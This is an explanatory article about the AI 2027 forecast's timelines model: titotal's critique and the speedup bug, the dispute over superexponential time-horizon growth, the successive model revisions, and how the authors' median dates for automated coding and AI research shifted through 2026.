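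The dispute also covered how rigorous the forecast appeared. In June, Lifland hesitated to add a prominent disclaimer because he feared that readers outside the rationalist community would conclude the forecast was useless. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. The supplement now has a disclaimer near the top, dated December 2025, that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

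The project launched the scenario with a bets and bounties programme that offered $100 to anyone who found an error, and it later gave titotal $500. When Lifland announced the award in June, he listed the graph, the withdrawn footnote and the inconsistency between the RE-Bench dates and the time horizon trend. He did not list the speedup bug, which turned out to matter more than any of these.

### The dispute over superexponential growth

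The authors rejected titotal's central criticism, that they had given 40–45% of the probability to a curve with little support. Another objection was that even a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds doesn't delay the date when the curve reaches infinity. They replied that such a start should shift the whole curve later.

Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. Under the model's formula, if the next doubling after that takes 4.5 months, the first must take about 16 years, and the whole climb takes about 160 years at the 2024 pace. So the nanosecond example doesn't refute superexponential growth, but it is harder to say whether there is good reason to expect this kind of growth from 15 minutes onwards.

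In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned in a footnote that superhuman AI might have an infinite time horizon, but they doubted it because success rates might keep falling as tasks got longer. titotal noted that this was the only argument for a curve that goes to infinity, and that they wouldn't endorse it. By December, Lifland had changed his mind and endorsed the argument. An AI that completes at least 80% of tasks at every length has an infinite 80% horizon by definition. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of computing power and algorithmic progress, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially.

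Lifland supported this with a thought experiment about human coders sped up 100 times. They could make 100 attempts in the time an ordinary coder takes to make one. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success and the coders can recognise a correct solution, they succeed about 87% of the time. The argument is weakened by the fact that real attempts at a long project are unlikely to be independent, since the same misunderstanding can ruin all of them.

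An infinite time horizon seemed unreasonable to titotal because, read literally, it means completing a task that would take a human forever. But the project defines task length by how long people take, so an AI with an infinite horizon needs only to match people on tasks of every length, with as much time as they get. In 2026, Daniel Filan, the host of the AXRP podcast, pointed out to Lifland that METR times only the people who succeed. If one person in 10,000 can do a task in an hour and an AI manages it 30% of the time, the AI is far better than most people but still falls short of the required success rate. Lifland agreed that this was unintuitive and said he preferred a definition in which the person always finishes eventually.

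Lifland's other argument supported the forecast's original claim that doublings get easier as tasks get longer. He argued that long projects depend on planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes, and that these skills can be reused within and across projects. titotal had the opposite intuition, because an amateur can get through a week-long job with tutorials while a year-long one needs somebody with years of experience, and because AI has fewer examples of long tasks to learn from. titotal also calculated that on the central curve, AI would advance from 1,000 to 10,000 work-years in about five weeks. Computing power, data and staff would hardly change in that time, and the model counts AI's help with research separately. Reusable skills could explain why doublings get easier, but Lifland's argument doesn't establish that progress would be that fast.

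Even if growth is superexponential, it may not follow the 10% rule. Lifland conceded in June that the choice was "fairly arbitrary". He later estimated how hard various jumps in time horizon would be, before working out what his answers implied for the formula. Comparing the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less progress than the last, while comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied 30%. By his own intuitions, the curve accelerates too much at short horizons and too little at long ones. He expected substantial acceleration to begin at horizons somewhere between weeks and months, but the April code started it at 15 minutes. He tried other formulas, found none that was better and comparably simple, and kept this one for the next model with a central reduction of 8%.

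The project nevertheless concluded in December 2025 that it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. In the 2026 interview, Lifland put it at about 90%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the newer one covers a wide range of rates, including cases where each doubling takes only 1% less time than the last, which is almost exponential in practice. He also described a test of his view. If AI is getting better at long tasks in particular, its success rate should start to fall less steeply as tasks get longer, and he thought this was perhaps not happening yet.

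Lifland told Filan that the method's two biggest limitations were the difficulty of setting the curve's shape and the wide disagreement over what time horizon a superhuman coder needs. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives most weight to a different measure, how much AI speeds up developers' work, partly because it is clearer what value of that measure corresponds to automated coding.

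## How far did the corrections move the forecast dates?

The forecasters reported three shifts in the median of the time-horizon-extension model, all with Lifland's parameters. Fixing the speedup bug alone moved the median nine months later. A revision dated 7 May 2025, six weeks before titotal's critique, had moved it 18 months later, from August 2027 to February 2029. When the AI Futures Project combined all the changes, the median was November 2029, 27 months after the original date.

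| Version | Time-horizon-extension median | Benchmarks-and-gaps median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, as published | Aug 2027 | Dec 2028 |
| April 2025, speedup bug fixed | About 9 months later | No separate figure |
| May 2025 update, bug still present | Feb 2029 | Mar 2030 |
| All changes together | Nov 2029 | No separate figure |

About two-thirds of the total shift came from changes that predated titotal's critique. The corrections nearly doubled the median wait for a superhuman coder, from 28 months after publication to 55. They also lowered the forecast chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

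The project called this a substantial change but a normal one for a young field. It cited an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which correcting some key parameters would move the median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. This comparison makes AI 2027's errors look less unusual, but it is also a reason to distrust the precise dates such models produce.

### The May 2025 update

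Lifland said that Peter Johnson, an outside critic of the model, had suggested or inspired all the May changes, though Johnson did not necessarily endorse them. The project later paid Johnson $500, the same as titotal. Lifland and Jurkovic's supplement lists how much each change moved the two medians, in months:

| Change | Time-horizon-extension | Benchmarks-and-gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | +13 | +8 |
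| Superexponential growth can begin partway through a run | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about the share of progress due to software | +3 | +2 |
| Central estimate of that share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of growth in research staff | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast of growth in computing power | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about how quickly doubling times shrink | +1 | +1 |
| **Overall change in the median** | **+18** | **+15** |

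The separate effects add up to 21 and 13 months, not 18 and 15. Lifland estimated each one from 5,000 random runs and warned that the results were not precise to within a month or two.

The biggest change was to how the model converts AI's help into algorithmic progress. In the April code, a progress multiplier of 5 made algorithmic progress five times as fast. The May version applies the multiplier to research effort, which it calculates from labour and computing power. It assumes that each doubling of total effort yields the same amount of progress, so each equal step of progress takes twice as much added effort as the one before. A large boost from AI therefore produces less progress than it did in April.

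The change to superexponential growth had opposite effects on the two models. The April code determined at the start of each run whether growth would be superexponential. The May version makes superexponential growth less likely at short time horizons and more likely at long ones. The time-horizon-extension model starts at 15 minutes, so only 25% of its runs now begin with superexponential growth, down from 45%. The benchmarks-and-gaps model applies the growth rules from a longer starting horizon, so the lower probability at short horizons affected it less.

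The update also widened the range of outcomes. In the time-horizon-extension model, the upper end of the 80% range moved from 2039 to 2052. The median was already later than the scenario's date of March 2027, and the revision pushed it later still. However, the most likely year moved from 2026 to 2027, the same year as the scenario's date.

In June, Lifland apologised for not having announced the update. He noted that the two revised models still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at roughly 25–40%. The speedup bug still affected those figures.

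### Does the nine-month figure apply to both models?

Lifland put more weight on the benchmarks-and-gaps model, but the project did not say how far the bug fix moved that model's median. The supplement's correction note is ambiguous because it appears in the description of the benchmarks-and-gaps model but refers only to a nine-month effect on "our model's SC median". The AI Futures Project's response links the nine months to the time-horizon-extension model. The appendix explains that the response focused on that model because titotal had, and the next model would drop the RE-Bench step.

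The effect on the benchmarks-and-gaps model was probably smaller, since its speedup step applies only to the period after AI has mastered RE-Bench. The simplified calculation used earlier gives a delay of about four months. The full simulation might give somewhat more, because the delay grows with the size of the gaps and some runs have very large gaps. If the fix had a similar effect on the May version, the corrected median would be around mid-2030.

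### Model outputs and the authors' own forecasts

At publication, Lifland's all-things-considered median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the median of either of his models. He thought that factors missing from the models were more likely to delay the date than to bring it forward. The corrections moved the time-horizon-extension median to late 2029 and the benchmarks-and-gaps median to at least March 2030. Both were then close to his own forecast, so the corrections gave him little reason to change it. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published his view that 2030 looked "more right" than the benchmarks-and-gaps model's original December 2028.

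In June 2025, Lifland replied to titotal that the critique was not strong enough to move the authors' overall median significantly. He later added an edit saying the resulting changes could plausibly move it significantly. He had written the original sentence before examining titotal's section on the speedup step, where the bug was.

Some accounts give Kokotajlo's median as 2027 and others as 2028, mainly because they refer to different times. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's dates reflect Kokotajlo's median in 2024. By publication Kokotajlo had moved to 2028, and Lifland said the timelines model was a significant reason. This fits a note that Kokotajlo and colleagues added to the scenario in November 2025, in which they wrote that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. AGI is a broader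 milestone than a superhuman coder, so the note doesn't give another median for the same event.

### The replacement model

On 31 December 2025 the project released a new model that replaced both April models. It combines their approaches by extending the time horizon trend and letting users add one gap between that trend and real work. It also tracks AI's skill at choosing experiments separately from its skill at coding. Each simulation starts in 2012, so the modellers can check it against the past before they look at the forecast. An ordinary run would now show the symptom of the speedup bug, a progress multiplier far below 1 in 2022.

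*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes a significant part of the new model's three-to-five-year delay in coding automation to a smaller early speedup from AI. The speedup bug had inflated that early speedup, but the new model did more than correct the formula. The project chose the model's structure and parameters using backcasts of AI's effect on research, the kind of test titotal had run. titotal's critique therefore influenced the new dates, but the project did not estimate by how much.

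The authors' own forecasts moved less than the model's did. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032, roughly one to two years later than their medians at publication. In January 2026 the project updated the announcement with a link to a clarification of how its forecasts had changed since AI 2027. Lifland's median was never the scenario's date of March 2027, so the five-year gap between that date and early 2032 overstates how much his forecast changed.

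### Superhuman coders and automated coders

The new forecasts were also for a different milestone, the *automated coder*. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition doesn't require a particular speed or number of agents, whereas a superhuman coder must meet 30-fold targets for both. Lifland described the superhuman coder as similar but "somewhat stronger".

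A company would therefore normally reach an automated coder first. If a forecaster's median moves from 2030 for a superhuman coder to 2032 for an automated coder, the delay for the same milestone is more than two years. A move to an earlier date can reflect the easier target rather than faster progress. But the gap between the two milestones may be short. In one calculation, the AI Futures Project treated the AI 2027 scenario as reaching an automated coder at the start of 2027, about two months before a superhuman coder.

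| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

### New evidence in 2026

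The April 2026 forecasts reversed most of the previous delay, almost entirely because of new evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cited a new version of METR's time horizon measurements and results for three recent models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough for him to cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

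Lifland's new doubling time was the same as the central estimate in the April 2025 forecast, but his median for an automated coder was mid-2030. That is nearly three years later than the original time-horizon-extension model's median for a superhuman coder, which is a more demanding milestone. Because the doubling times match, the difference must come from the other inputs, the structure of the new model and his adjustments to its output.

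In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures of progress were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75% in July as more data came in. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The calculation doesn't depend on the faulty formula, but it assumes that progress will keep the same pace relative to the scenario, which predicts rapid acceleration.

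The August forecasts are harder to attribute to a single cause. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two ways of predicting coding automation, one from AI companies' revenue and one from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes exponential growth in uplift minus one, the same kind of quantity that the April 2025 code had failed to interpolate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, would be 20 for an automated coder, and that uplift minus one was doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or about 4.25 doublings, which at that rate takes 21 months and gives May 2028.

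His overall median was earlier, November 2027. He mostly followed the full model, in which automation speeds up progress further, and moved its result one month earlier to account for the scenario comparison. The same update corrected an approximation that had made an automated coder arrive too soon, so this correction partly offset the shift to earlier dates. The forecasters also decided to assume that AI would progress as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. Some had already assumed this, so small differences from earlier forecasts are hard to interpret.

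### The November 2026 forecast

The largest revision followed METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They calculated that this put the acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

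All the authors now expected a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with this AI would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. The new milestone covers research as well as coding, so the forecast suggests that automated coding would also arrive by 2027. If so, Lifland's 2030 median for a superhuman coder, which he had defended in August, would look too late.

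This revision came from new evidence that went against the replacement model. Three months earlier, the model's most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. When the authors kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 made the date later. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

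METR's estimate is much closer to the result of the original speedup bug than to that of the intended formula. In the simplified run described earlier, with Lifland's central multipliers and 60 months of progress at the 2024 rate to cover, the faulty formula makes overall progress about 1.8 times as fast as in 2024 by November 2026, while the intended formula gives about 1.2. The new estimate is 1.7, although the bottom of METR's range would imply about 1.2. Correcting an error can therefore move a forecast further from what later happens. This doesn't justify the faulty formula, which still gives impossible values for 2022, and METR studied only one company.

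Some commentators thought the authors had changed their forecasts too much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that shorter timelines were warranted but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that extra computing power for experiments was a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI's contribution could be smaller than 1.7. Tadepalli also argued that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon match top experts in other fields, where collecting data may be slower. That objection applies mainly to the authors' 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, and less to their forecast for automated research.
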